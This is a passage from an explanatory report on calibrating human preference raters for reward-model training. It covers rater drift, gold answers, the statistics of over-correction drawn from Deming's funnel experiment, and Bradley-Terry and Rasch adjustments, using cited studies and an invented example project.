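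A rater can also be consistent and careful but answer a different question from the one the manager intended. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person reads as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Each may judge consistently, so consistency checks will not reveal the difference. The researchers suggest interviewing raters about how they read the criteria, or looking for items that groups of raters judge differently even though they judge other items similarly.

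Inconsistency can also be misleading, because some items offer no basis for a preference. In the PRISM dataset, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone scored identical content at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people with no real opinion, and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive the next time.

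These categories depend on how the researchers interpreted the content, and the scores were for single answers rather than comparisons. Still, a manager who picks repeat items at random will include some that even her best raters judge differently each time. She should choose comparisons that trusted raters judge consistently, and use their results to set the expected rate of consistency.

### Whether disagreement is an error

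The choice of reference also depends on what the labels are for. Röttger and colleagues distinguish two ways of collecting them. In the prescriptive paradigm, raters apply one standard, set out in the guidelines, regardless of their own views. In the descriptive paradigm, they report those views, as in a survey.

A company has good reasons to want one written standard. It has to decide how its chatbot should behave, much as a social network has to decide which posts to remove, and the standard gives every rater the same target. Disagreements then help the company find places where someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need work. Röttger and colleagues add that outsiders can read and challenge a written standard, but not the raters' unstated tastes.

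Critics of this approach argue that a standard can erase real differences of opinion. Röttger and colleagues cite findings that young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ are more likely than others to rate random social media comments as toxic. If a manager corrected those raters until they matched the majority, agreement would rise, but the data would no longer contain their view.

The loss would also affect the reward model. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a short answer and 30% a detailed one. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that split into a score gap of 0.85. If feedback persuades most of the minority to switch, so that 95% choose the short answer, the gap grows to 2.9. The language model would then learn that short answers are far better, even though 30% of raters had preferred the detailed one.

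The descriptive approach works poorly with a small group of raters, because capturing the range of opinion on each item takes dozens or even hundreds of people. One project that Röttger and colleagues describe collected labels from 641 people, but on only 15 examples. The invented project has twenty raters and one label per comparison, so leaving the raters uncorrected would preserve the opinions of twenty people whom a vendor happened to hire. Röttger and colleagues regard neither paradigm as better in general, but they object to projects that choose neither and end up with labels that represent no population and follow no consistent standard.

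Defenders of calibration can also reply that a manager can correct effort and rule-following without correcting opinion. She can require raters to read both answers, check factual claims and ignore the order of the answers, while leaving them free to prefer a warm tone or a dry one. Zhang and colleagues did much of this for Community Alignment, where raters followed their own opinions but had to pass attention tests and justify some of their choices. This reply meets most of the objection if the manager corrects raters only when a written rule decides the comparison.

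It isn't always clear whether a rater has broken a rule or expressed an opinion. Choosing the longer answer breaks a rule if the guidelines tell raters to penalize padding, but if they don't mention length, it may reflect a sincere preference for detail. Asking raters for their reasons helps distinguish judgments about content, such as "it covers the side effects", from judgments about length alone, such as "it is longer". Ghafouri and colleagues similarly distinguish raters who read the criteria differently, and so need a clearer question, from raters who hold different values, whose disagreement should be kept in the data.

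### People who change their minds

A rater's earlier label is a fair reference only if he still holds the view behind it. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues tested how stable such views are by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 choices. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks and passed the attention checks.

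On average, people changed their answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were steadiest when one patient was ahead on seven of eight characteristics, such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list, and changed their answers more when each patient was ahead on four. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session. A person's models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart, so some people may have changed how they decided as well as individual answers.

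When someone's answer changes, which answer to use depends on why it changed. Participants whose answers were steadier than most tended to rely on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, which would make their earlier choices a better reflection of their considered view, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor the later choices. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

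The participants were laypeople making imaginary decisions with no guidelines, so trained raters comparing chatbot answers may be more consistent. But trained raters also receive feedback, which is meant to change their judgments. If a manager tells a rater in week two that he overvalues length, some of his week-three labels should contradict those from week one. A check that repeats a comparison before and after the feedback would count his improvement as inconsistency. A repeat check meant to measure attention should therefore show the comparison both times between the same two rounds of feedback and under the same version of the guidelines.

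### Criteria that change during grading

The people who write the rubric can change their minds too. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine software developers grade the output of a language model that extracted names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing unexpected kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept output in which most items were proper nouns.

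One of the five twice gave an output a bad grade they didn't believe it deserved, only to stay consistent with earlier grades. A repeat check would reward this, although the later opinion was probably better informed.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because people adapted them to whatever the model produced. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after seeing output. It raises the question of how much of this is a real change in standards and how much is a response to the particular examples people saw.

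Both studies concern people devising their own criteria, and the one by Shankar and colleagues is very small. They offer little evidence about raters who apply a finished rubric, and apply more directly to the experts who write guidelines and choose gold answers. This is especially true in preference work, where each batch may come from a newer model with new faults. An expert who wrote gold answers in week one, when the model mainly made factual errors, may judge the same pairs differently in week five, after reading hundreds of accurate but padded answers. Raters who follow the new guidelines will then fail the old gold items, and their measured accuracy will drop.

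To keep gold answers current, the manager can record which version of the guidelines each one follows. Whenever the guidelines change, she can have experts re-judge a sample of old gold items without seeing the original answers. If the experts disagree with an old answer, she should correct or retire that item before using it to judge a rater.

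## When calibration lowers variance and when it raises it

Sound gold answers give the manager a fixed target, but her weekly measurement of each rater still depends partly on chance. If she corrects a rater for a low score that was due to chance, she pushes him away from the target. Calibration helps only if enough of the variation in the labels comes from the raters and she can measure that part well enough to correct it.

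### Where the variance comes from

Consider a rater's lean toward long answers, meaning how much more often he picks the longer answer than the correct standard would. If he picks it in 54% of comparisons and the standard would pick it in 50%, his lean is 4 points. The reward model learns from all the labels together, so the average lean of a batch matters more than any one rater's. That average varies for four reasons:

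- stable differences between raters, with variance σ_s²;
- each rater's own change over time, σ_d²;
- change shared by all raters, σ_c²;
- random error in single labels, σ_e².

If these are independent, and R raters supply n labels each, the variance of the batch's average lean is

Var(average) = σ_c² + (σ_s² + σ_d²) / R + σ_e² / (R · n)

Exam researchers call this kind of accounting generalizability theory. Harik, Clauser and colleagues (2009) applied it to examiners' strictness on a US medical licensing exam in *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*.

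Collecting more labels from the same raters shrinks only the last term, while adding raters shrinks the last two. No quantity in the formula reduces shared change. Averaging over several weeks would reduce a shared change that comes and goes, but not one that lasts.

Suppose that in the invented project the stable leans have a standard deviation of 4 points, individual and shared changes each have a standard deviation of 2 points, and raters are 90% accurate. A wrong choice of the longer answer counts as +100 points, a wrong choice of the shorter as −100, and a correct choice as 0, so the random error of one label has a variance of about 1,000. The table gives each term in squared points.

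| Weekly batch | Shared change | Rater terms | Random error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 raters, 500 labels each | 4 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 5.10 |
| 20 raters, 1,000 labels each | 4 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 5.05 |
| 40 raters, 500 labels each | 4 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 4.55 |
| 200 raters, 500 labels each | 4 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 4.11 |

Doubling the number of labels per rater reduces the variance by 1%, and hiring ten times as many raters reduces it by about a fifth. The result depends on the invented size of the shared change, which is probably the hardest of the four to measure in a real project.

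### Removing labels and correcting raters

A batch check reduces random error if experts find and redo the wrong labels, but that error was only 0.1 of the total of 5.1. Redoing the labels also helps the reward model, because random errors shrink the differences between scores. If 90% of careful raters would prefer one answer, a 10% rate of random mistakes lowers the recorded share to 82%, and the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula falls from 2.2 to 1.5.

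A buyer can also drop the labels of the two raters with the strongest leans, which would lower the rater terms from 1.0 to about 0.7. Feedback that moved all twenty raters halfway to the standard would lower those terms to 0.25. It would also cut the shared term from 4 to 1, as long as the gold answers had not shifted along with the raters.

An inspector can also look for a shared shift, but estimating the batch's lean from 200 expert-checked labels gives a standard error of 2.2 points, which is larger than the typical shift of 2 points. The week's 500 gold items give a standard error of 1.4 points, only because there are more of them.

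Calibration can lower variance and still make labels worse. A batch's expected squared distance from the correct standard is its variance plus the square of its bias, and calibration can increase the bias. Suppose the experts who wrote the gold answers lean 6 points toward long responses. Feedback that moves every rater halfway to the gold answers cuts the variance from 5.1 to about 1.4 but gives the raters an average bias of 3 points. The expected squared distance rises to 9 + 1.4 = 10.4, about twice what it was before calibration.

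The manager would see only improvement, because her raters would agree more with one another and with the gold answers. With these numbers, calibration does harm once the gold answers lean by more than about 4 points. Experts with that lean would also miss the problem in a batch check, but they would check only a sample, so most of the labels would stay as the raters made them.

### Deming's funnel experiment

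The feedback in that example moved each rater by exactly the right amount, which would require the manager to know that rater's true lean. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming devised an experiment to show what can happen when she doesn't. As the Deming Institute describes it, an operator drops marbles through a funnel onto a paper target. The marbles scatter even when the funnel stays still, and the operator moves it to try to bring them closer to the target. Deming called adjustments that make a process worse "tampering".

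Quality America's *Tampering effects and diagnosis* reproduces Deming's four rules for moving the funnel. The first is to leave it alone. The second is to move it after every drop by the size of the last error, in the opposite direction. This doubles the variance, even though it sounds sensible.

To see why, let m_k be the funnel's distance from the target at drop k, and e_k the random scatter of that marble, with variance σ². The marble lands at m_k + e_k. Moving the funnel back by that amount puts it at

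m_(k+1) = m_k − (m_k + e_k) = −e_k

so the next marble lands at e_(k+1) − e_k. Its position now contains two independent errors, with a total variance of 2σ².

An operator who corrects only a fraction g of each error does less damage. The funnel then moves to (1 − g) · m_k − g · e_k, and in the long run the variance V of its position satisfies

V = (1 − g)² · V + g² · σ², which gives V = σ² · g / (2 − g)

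Adding the scatter of the next marble gives a total variance of σ² · 2 / (2 − g). A full correction doubles the variance, a correction of one half multiplies it by 1.33, and a correction of one fifth multiplies it by 1.11. As long as the process is stable, making no correction keeps the variance lowest.

In preference work, the rater's standard corresponds to the funnel and his weekly gold results to the marble. With 25 gold items, the manager's estimate of the rater's lean has a variance of 1,000 / 25 = 40, or a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Even if the rater has no lean, his misses will favor one side by two or more in about one week in three, and the estimate will then be at least 8 points. If the manager corrected him by the full estimate every week, his lean would vary with a standard deviation of 6.3 points, which would affect the 475 labels without gold answers.

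He may also overcorrect. If each correction is 50% too large (g = 1.5), the standard deviation of his lean rises to 11 points. At g = 2 or above, it grows without limit.

Deming's fourth rule places the funnel over where the last marble came to rest. Each random error then carries over into the next drop, and the variance grows in proportion to the number of drops. A manager follows this rule if she takes each week's gold standard from the previous week's majority labels. Small random errors would add up, and she would have no reference outside the project to check whether the standard had moved.

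Engineers disagree about how widely the warning applies. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, accepts that active control sometimes raises variance, but says this seldom happens in continuous process industries, which have used it with excellent results for decades. In a chemical plant, for example, a new shipment of raw material that throws off one reading will probably throw off the next, so a correction based on the first reading removes part of an error that would otherwise continue. The effect of calibration similarly depends on whether a rater's errors persist or scatter randomly around a stable average. The crowd workers whose accuracy barely changed over months were close to the stable case, while some of the individual examiners followed over years were closer to the persistent one.

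### Correcting a rater who drifts

A random walk is a simple model of lasting change. Each week the rater's lean moves by a random step with variance q, and the next week's step starts from wherever the last one left him. If the manager corrects a fraction g of each reading, the variance of his lean settles at

V = (g² · σ² + q) / (g · (2 − g))

Suppose q is 5% of the measurement variance σ². In the invented project, the typical weekly step is then 1.4 points. The best constant correction is g = 0.2, and V settles at (0.04 + 0.05) / 0.36 = 0.25 times σ², a standard deviation of 3.2 points. Without correction, V grows by 0.05 σ² every week. The table shows V as a multiple of σ² for a rater who starts exactly on target.

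| Weeks since the start | No correction | One fifth of each reading | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.05 |

Even the best constant correction is worse than no correction for the first four steps, because it responds to noise before much drift has built up. It is better only from the fifth step, which is the last week of a six-week contract. Averaged over the six weeks, V is 0.14 σ² with the corrections and 0.125 σ² without them. A full correction is far worse than either.

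When raters start on target, a manager would therefore do better to keep checking their gold results but recalibrate the raters only after evidence of drift has accumulated, as a CUSUM alarm requires.

More gold items make each reading more reliable and justify a larger correction. The next table keeps the weekly drift at 1.4 points.

| Gold items per rater each week | Best constant correction | Long-run standard deviation of lean | First step at which correcting wins |
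|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 3.2 points | Fifth |
| 50 | 0.27 | 2.7 points | Fourth |
| 100 | 0.36 | 2.4 points | Third |

The last row would take up a fifth of each rater's working time. Pooling takes less time when all the raters drift together. The group's 500 weekly gold items measure its average lean with a variance of 2, so if that average moves by 1.4 points a week, the best correction is 0.62, and correcting beats not correcting from the second step on. Even a short contract leaves time to correct the whole group, though seldom to correct one rater's slow drift.

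The calculation also changes if raters start off target. The statistician Frank Grubbs analyzed the same problem in 1954 for factory machines that start production after a bad setup. *A unifying view of some process adjustment methods* (2003) shows that his adjustment rules and several later ones are cases of the Kalman filter, a method that weighs each new reading against the estimate from earlier ones. Large corrections make sense at first, when the manager knows little about the rater, and smaller ones later.

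Suppose new raters' leans have a standard deviation of 6.3 points, the same as the error of a weekly reading. The best corrections are then 50% of the first reading, 35% of the second, 29% of the third, 25% of the fourth and 23% of the fifth. Over six weeks, V averages 0.48 σ² under this schedule, 0.57 σ² with a constant correction of one fifth, and 1.13 σ² with none. In a short contract, calibration therefore helps mostly by bringing poorly aligned raters onto the standard in the first week or two, so it helps less when the buyer has already trained and screened the raters.

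Partial corrections lag behind a rater who drifts steadily in one direction. If he moves one point a week toward long answers and each week's correction is a fifth of his measured error, he will eventually settle five points off target, where each correction only cancels the next week's drift. *Some properties of EWMA feedback quality adjustment schemes* derives the best fraction to correct when a random walk also trends in one direction. A manager who suspects such a trend should correct a larger fraction than the simple model advises.

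Feedback to people only approximates any of these models. A manager can turn a funnel screw by a fifth of an error, but she can't reduce a rater's preference for length by exactly 1.6 points. She can show him two comparisons he got wrong and explain why. He may ignore her, change how he judges every long answer, or return to his old habit after a few days. An explanation may also make him more careful in general, which would reduce his random error, an effect the funnel doesn't have. The formulas are more useful for deciding when to respond to small, noisy differences than for deciding how strong the feedback should be.

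### Experiments on feedback and training

The most direct test of how feedback affects drift was inconclusive. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated how severely raters marked an essay from a California school exam in each of five successive periods. They gave the results to table leaders, who interpreted them and reported to the raters. The raters drifted toward the mean, which is consistent with feedback working. But the planned comparison with a control condition failed, and the researchers believed contamination among the table leaders was the reason. Without that comparison, the convergence could also have come from practice or from raters adjusting to one another.

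Hettiachchi and colleagues found that feedback on gold items helped crowd workers mark faces. This is stronger evidence, but the task has fairly clear answers. Hata and colleagues found that giving crowd workers a running accuracy score without explanations made no significant difference.

Research on language tests suggests that initial training matters more than practice. Davis (2014) found that experienced teachers scored with acceptable severity and consistency in their first session, before any training and before seeing the rubric. Example responses may have been enough to show them how to use the scale. Training then raised their agreement with one another and with reference scores, while further experience had little apparent effect on their scoring patterns. People with no teaching background might have needed the training more.

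The form of training may matter little. In *The Effectiveness and Efficiency of Distributed Online, Regional Online, and Regional Face-to-Face*, Wolfe, Matthews and Vickers compared three ways to train essay raters. They found no clear differences in qualification rates or rating quality, although online training was considerably faster. Every group received training, so the result doesn't show how untrained raters would have done.

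Raters may need recalibrating less often than some programs assume. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, had 46 experienced raters score up to 630 essays each from the GRE, a US graduate admissions test. The effect of first-day calibration lasted through at least three scoring days, and the researchers concluded that calibrating less often than daily was unlikely to reduce accuracy. They caution that the mix of essay scores differed from ordinary work and that accuracy may depend on the type of prompt. Three days is also much shorter than a six-week contract. The trained examiners in Congdon and McQueen's study still changed in severity between rating days, so initial training does not keep every rater's severity stable.

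A calibration test can help a manager choose raters even if it teaches them nothing. Ricker-Pedley (2011), in *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, asked 45 raters to score 75 calibration essays and then 100 more as if in ordinary work. Raters who were more accurate on the first set tended to be more accurate on the second. A ten-essay test sorted raters into the same groups as the 75-essay test 87% of the time, though the longer test was more reliable. A stricter rule, which also failed anyone with a badly discrepant score, predicted exact agreement better but sorted raters much less accurately when the test was short. These results support screening raters before work begins, but they don't show that later calibration improves anyone's scoring.

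The instructions may need correcting before the raters do. In the Deming Institute's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)*, a classroom version of Deming's lesson, volunteers launched objects from a catapult at a target. Their results varied most when they made whatever adjustments they thought necessary. The results varied much less once the team had stopped the catapult from moving and agreed on one way to hold and launch it.

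Clearer instructions had a similar benefit in a preference project at Meta. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is a test for reward models that judge answers about images. More than half of the items came with known answers, and three expert annotators judged each of the others. In pilot rounds, some annotators objected to ambiguous details, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions. The share of yes-or-no correctness judgments on which all three annotators agreed rose from 0.61 to 0.75, and the rate of non-disagreement about which answer was better rose from 0.63 to 0.75.

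Three people answering yes-or-no questions by coin toss would all agree on a quarter of them. If every item were equally hard, the rise in unanimous agreement to 0.75 would mean that each expert's chance of departing from the usual answer had fallen from about 15% to 9%. That is a large improvement for a change of wording, but the paper reports no control group, so practice between pilots may have contributed. Part of the gain came from asking an easier question. Annotators who ignore minor faults will agree more, but a reward model trained on their labels will learn less about those faults.

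### A shared change that agreement would miss

None of these experiments tested for a change that affects all preference raters at once. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that sustained stress could cause such a change by leading raters to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. The stress might come from distressing prompts in the preference work, or from safety labeling that the same people do for the same vendor. The paper contains no data from raters, and most of its evidence about working conditions comes from content moderation, so the effect remains a hypothesis.

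The paper's arithmetic shows why a small shift could matter. If raters make 20% of their labels under strain, and strain adds 15 percentage points to the chance that they choose the validating answer, the average chance rises by 3 points. For two evenly matched answers, that adds about 0.12 to the reward model's score gap. Training can amplify this gap, depending on how strongly a penalty holds the language model to its earlier behavior. At a penalty strength of 0.1, the odds of the favored answer over the other would roughly triple under the paper's formula for an ideally trained model.

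More raters would not remove the shift. Shared working conditions would also make each extra rater less informative about the true average, which the paper illustrates with the Kish design effect:

effective number of raters = N / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

where N is the total number of raters, n is the number who share the same conditions, and ρ is the correlation between their judgments. With teams of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a workforce of 1,000 counts as only about 48 independent raters. The paper chose these values for illustration, since nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference raters. In the invented project, shared change makes up 4 of the 24 squared points of variance between judgments before random error, so ρ is one sixth and the twenty raters count as about five.

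If all the raters shifted together, checking their agreement would not reveal the problem. Testing the reward model on held-out labels would not reveal it either, because the same raters made those labels. Gold answers from experts working under different conditions could reveal it, if they covered prompts about grief, loneliness or crisis, where the paper expects the effect to be strongest.

The central prediction is that a rater's preference for unconditional validation will rise with his cumulative exposure to distressing material. Laboratories could test this with records they may already hold. If preferences remain stable after allowing for changes in prompts, models and guidelines, that would count against the hypothesis. But a rise would not prove that stress was the cause, because a rater who sees more distressing prompts may also be learning what people in distress find helpful.

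## Comparing labels between raters and between batches

The reward model in the invented project has to combine the judgments of twenty people over six weeks, so a label from one rater in week one should mean the same as a label from another in week six. A buyer can use feedback to bring raters closer together, or leave their differences and adjust for them afterward. How much she has to adjust for depends on the kind of label, because comparing two answers automatically removes one common difference between raters.

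### What cancels in a comparison

A strict rater marks both answers down equally, so his severity cancels when he compares them. His other habits don't cancel. A statistician can add them to the Bradley-Terry model by first calculating the gap as this rater sees it:

d = r(A) − r(B) + w · (L(A) − L(B)) + b · o

L is an answer's length in hundreds of words, and w is any extra weight he gives to length. A similar term could represent accuracy or tone. His pull toward the answer he reads first is b, and o is 1 if A comes first and −1 if B does. His choice then follows

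P(chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(t − a · d))

P(chooses B) = 1 / (1 + e^(t + a · d))

and he records a tie the rest of the time. Here a is his consistency, and t is his threshold for calling a tie. The table applies these formulas to a pair in which A is better by 1 point, while B is 200 words longer and comes first.

| Rater | Chooses A | Chooses B | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the shared scores (a = 1, all else 0) | 73% | 27% | 0% |
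| Three points stricter | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| Gives extra weight to length (w = 0.5) | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Favors the first answer (b = 0.5) | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| Half as consistent (a = 0.5) | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| Quick to call a tie (t = 0.62) | 59% | 17% | 24% |

The rater who favors the first answer and the inconsistent rater both choose A 62% of the time here, but swapping the answers would distinguish them. The rater who favors the first answer would then choose A 82% of the time, while the inconsistent rater's rate wouldn't change. If the software shuffles the order, the position bias averages out almost completely, and the rater who favors the first answer chooses A 72% of the time. Shuffling doesn't reduce the effect of a preference for length, because the longer answer is longer in either position.

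In comparative judgment, a method used in exam research, examiners decide which of two scripts is better instead of giving each a mark, so differences in their severity cancel out. Pollitt (2012) argued that this reduces the need to standardize judges, since they no longer have to agree on what a mark means. Critics reply that judges can still value different things, such as neat expression or original argument. They also distrust some of the high reliability figures for the method, because software that picks each new pair from earlier results can make judges look more consistent than they are.

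For preference labels, Pollitt's argument justifies dropping the part of rater training that teaches people how harshly to score. Raters still need guidance on how to weigh length against accuracy. They also need guidance on recording the strength of a preference, because one rater may choose "much better" where another would choose "slightly better".

### Fourteen batches at Meta

Labels from different batches are harder to compare, because both the answers and the raters change. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,418,091 comparisons that Meta collected in 14 weekly batches. Raters picked the better answer and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". Over the 14 batches, the share in the lowest category rose sharply, while the share marked "significantly better" fell. The researchers attribute this to the models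 improving, which left raters choosing between two equally good answers.

This explanation is plausible, but other things changed over the same weeks. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as Meta added raters and the existing ones became faster. The average example, including the earlier conversation, grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens (words or pieces of words). Meta also told raters to start with simple prompts and move on to harder ones. New raters unsure of the guidelines and raters tired of reading long conversations may have chosen the lowest category more often. That category covers both "negligibly better" and "unsure", so a rater who sees no difference gives the same label as one who can't decide.

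Raters also agree less often when the two answers are closer in quality, even if the raters haven't changed. If two raters each choose the better answer with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The table takes p from the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Gap between the answers | Chance of choosing the better one | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
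| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |

In the formula, agreement depends only on the product of rater consistency and the typical gap, so the agreement rate can't show which of the two changed. Agreement would fall from 79% to 61% whether the gap halved from 2 to 1 or the gap stayed at 2 and every rater became half as consistent. A buyer who saw this fall might order retraining even if only the gap had changed.

Touvron and colleagues report that Meta's raters also agreed more on distinct pairs than on similar ones. On the helpfulness test set, their helpfulness reward model matched the human choice in 80.7% of "significantly better" comparisons but only 54.7% of those in the lowest category. A fixed target, such as the 90% agreement rule in Cheems, would therefore become harder to meet as a model improved. Raters might meet it by discussing more cases until they agreed, or by learning to guess what their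 colleagues would say.

The changing mix of answers may change how raters use the labels. Levari and colleagues (2018) found that people widen a category when its instances become rare. People looking for blue dots began to call some purple dots blue once blue ones were scarce. A preference rater who seldom sees a large difference might similarly start calling moderately better answers "significantly better". If that happened at Meta, the fall in strong preferences understated how far the answers had converged. But judging the color of a dot is very different from comparing two chatbot answers, so this is only a possibility.

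### Using anchors to separate raters from answers

Suppose the invented project takes 200 comparisons from its first batch as anchors and mixes them into the fifth without telling the raters. If raters called 20% of the anchors ties the first time and 30% the second time, the raters or their instructions have changed. If the tie rate stays at 20% for the anchors and rises to 30% only for the new comparisons, the answers being compared have become closer in quality.

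The manager has to allow for chance. If she treats the two sets of anchor labels as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.2 · 0.8 / 200 + 0.3 · 0.7 / 200) = 4.3 percentage points

so the 95% interval for the 10-point rise runs from about 2 to 18 points. She can narrow it by looking at how individual anchors changed. Suppose 35 went from a winner to a tie and 15 went from a tie to a winner. The standard error is then

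√(35 + 15 − 20² / 200) / 200 = 3.5 percentage points

where 20 is the net number of new ties. The interval narrows to about 3 to 17 points.

With these numbers, a test using 200 anchors would detect a true 10-point rise about 80% of the time. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% as often would take about 1,100 anchors if the two sets of labels were independent. The test also measures only the change for the group as a whole. If each of the twenty raters labels ten anchors in each batch, the standard error of the change in one rater's rate is about 19 points.

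Often both the raters and the answers have changed. If ties rise from 20% to 25% on the anchors and from 20% to 35% on new comparisons, the manager might attribute 5 of the 15 points to the raters and 10 to the answers. The 10-point estimate would have a margin of error of about 8 points. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from having only 200 anchors, so collecting more new labels would barely reduce it.

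This subtraction assumes that the raters' new standard affects old and new comparisons equally. In the formula above, raising t from 0.41 to 0.62 increases ties between equally good answers from 20% to 30%, but only from 9% to 13% when the gap is 2. The anchors therefore need to include about as many close comparisons as the new work does. Anchors taken only from the first batch will become less representative as the models improve. Raters who have since read hundreds of better answers may also judge two old ones differently without changing how they judge new ones.

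### Why batches need an overlap

If two batches share neither raters nor items, their labels can't show whether the raters or the answers differ. For comparisons between answers, doubling every quality gap in a model of the second batch and halving every rater's consistency leaves the predicted choices unchanged. For scores of single answers, adding one point to every answer's quality and one point to every rater's severity leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Collecting more labels of the same kind would never rule out either alternative.

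| What the batches share | Possible reasons for a higher tie rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Closer answers, different raters, or both |
| Raters only | Closer answers, or the same raters with a new standard |
| Items only | On the shared items, new raters with a different standard |
| Raters and items | On the shared items, the same raters with a new standard |

Exam researchers call this requirement connectedness, and the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009) treats it as a condition for assigning work to raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) give the same advice for AI data in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*. They recommend three to five raters per answer, but say this isn't enough if one group of raters works on items that nobody outside the group sees.

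Batches can also be compared indirectly, but less precisely. Suppose each batch shares a different set of 200 anchors with the next. To compare the first batch with the sixth, the manager has to add up five differences. If their errors are independent and each difference has a standard error of 4.3 points, the total has a standard error of 9.6 points. Using the same 200 anchors in every batch would keep the standard error at 4.3 points, but raters would be more likely to remember the anchors.

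### Adjusting the labels and leaving the raters alone

Where batches overlap enough, a buyer has a third option besides inspecting batches and correcting raters. She can let the raters carry on, record who made each label and when, and have a statistician estimate each rater's habits and remove the effect of those habits from the scores. This avoids overcorrecting a rater because of one unlucky week. If an adjustment turns out to be wrong, the statistician can redo it from the original labels, whereas a manager can't take back feedback that has already changed how a rater judges. The exam boards that withheld feedback in order to adjust all of an examiner's marks later relied on the same idea.

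This approach also uses far more data than gold items provide, and it needs no expert labels. The 25 gold items a week in the invented project measure a rater's lean toward long answers with a standard error of 6.3 points. If the software assigns comparisons at random, a rater's other labels should cover roughly the same mix of answers as everyone else's. If he picks the longer answer in 60% of 500 comparisons and the other raters pick it in 50% of theirs, the standard error of that difference is a little over 2 points.

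Adjustment may be especially attractive to AI companies. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that large testing companies employ many highly trained raters, while AI projects often rely on smaller groups of temporary workers, where a few unusual raters can noticeably affect the results. They still think good training and project design should come first, but say that both are expensive.

The usual tool for scores is the many-facet Rasch model, which dates from 1989. It gives the odds that a rater will award a score of k instead of k − 1:

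ln( P(k) / P(k − 1) ) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

Here θ is the quality of the answer, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, ρ is the rater's severity, and τ_k is the difficulty of moving up to score k. If θ is 1 and everything else is 0, the higher score is 2.7 times as likely as the lower one. If the rater's severity is also 1, the two scores are equally likely.

A computer finds the values that make the recorded scores most probable. Two raters might score the same fifty answers on a seven-point scale and average 5.2 and 4.4. If the stricter rater then gives 4.6 to an answer that only she has seen, a simple adjustment would raise it to about 5.4. The Rasch model makes a similar adjustment but works with odds, so an adjusted score can't go past the end of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also give each rater a separate set of thresholds (τ), because some people avoid very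 high and very low scores. A rater who keeps to the middle of the scale has thresholds that are far apart.

### Allowing for changing severity

The standard model assumes that a rater's severity never changes. Statisticians can instead estimate a separate severity for each day or week, but these estimates are noisy when a rater has scored only a little work in each period. A later extension links each period to the one before:

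severity this week = severity last week + a random step

The model estimates how much each rater's severity typically changes from week to week. It uses data from neighboring weeks to steady the estimates for raters whose severity changes little, and allows the estimates to vary more for raters whose severity changes a lot.

The simulations used 100 to 500 students, five or ten raters, and three or five periods. Raters' starting severities had a standard deviation of 1. On that scale, the link reduced the typical error in estimates of rater severity for each period by an average of 0.08 when every rater scored every essay, and by 0.12 when only two raters scored each one. So it helped more when the data was sparse, as preference data usually is. But the simulated raters drifted the way the model assumes, which favors the model.

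The model also did well on real essays by 134 Japanese university students, which ten raters scored over four days. Researchers told three other raters to become steadily stricter, become steadily more lenient, or alternate from day to day, and the model's estimates reproduced all three patterns. The model detected changes in some of the ten ordinary raters too, though nobody knows how their severity really changed. Four days of marking is too little to show how well the model would work over a contract lasting months, and raters who drift on purpose are easier to spot than most.

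### Rasch models in AI evaluation

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the Rasch model to data that OpenAI collected for Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project. Fifteen raters produced 6,312 ratings of news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models. They scored each summary from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. In the model's estimates, three raters were fairly lenient and three were fairly severe, and one of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale. Adjusting for differences between raters changed the ranking of the 19 sources considerably.

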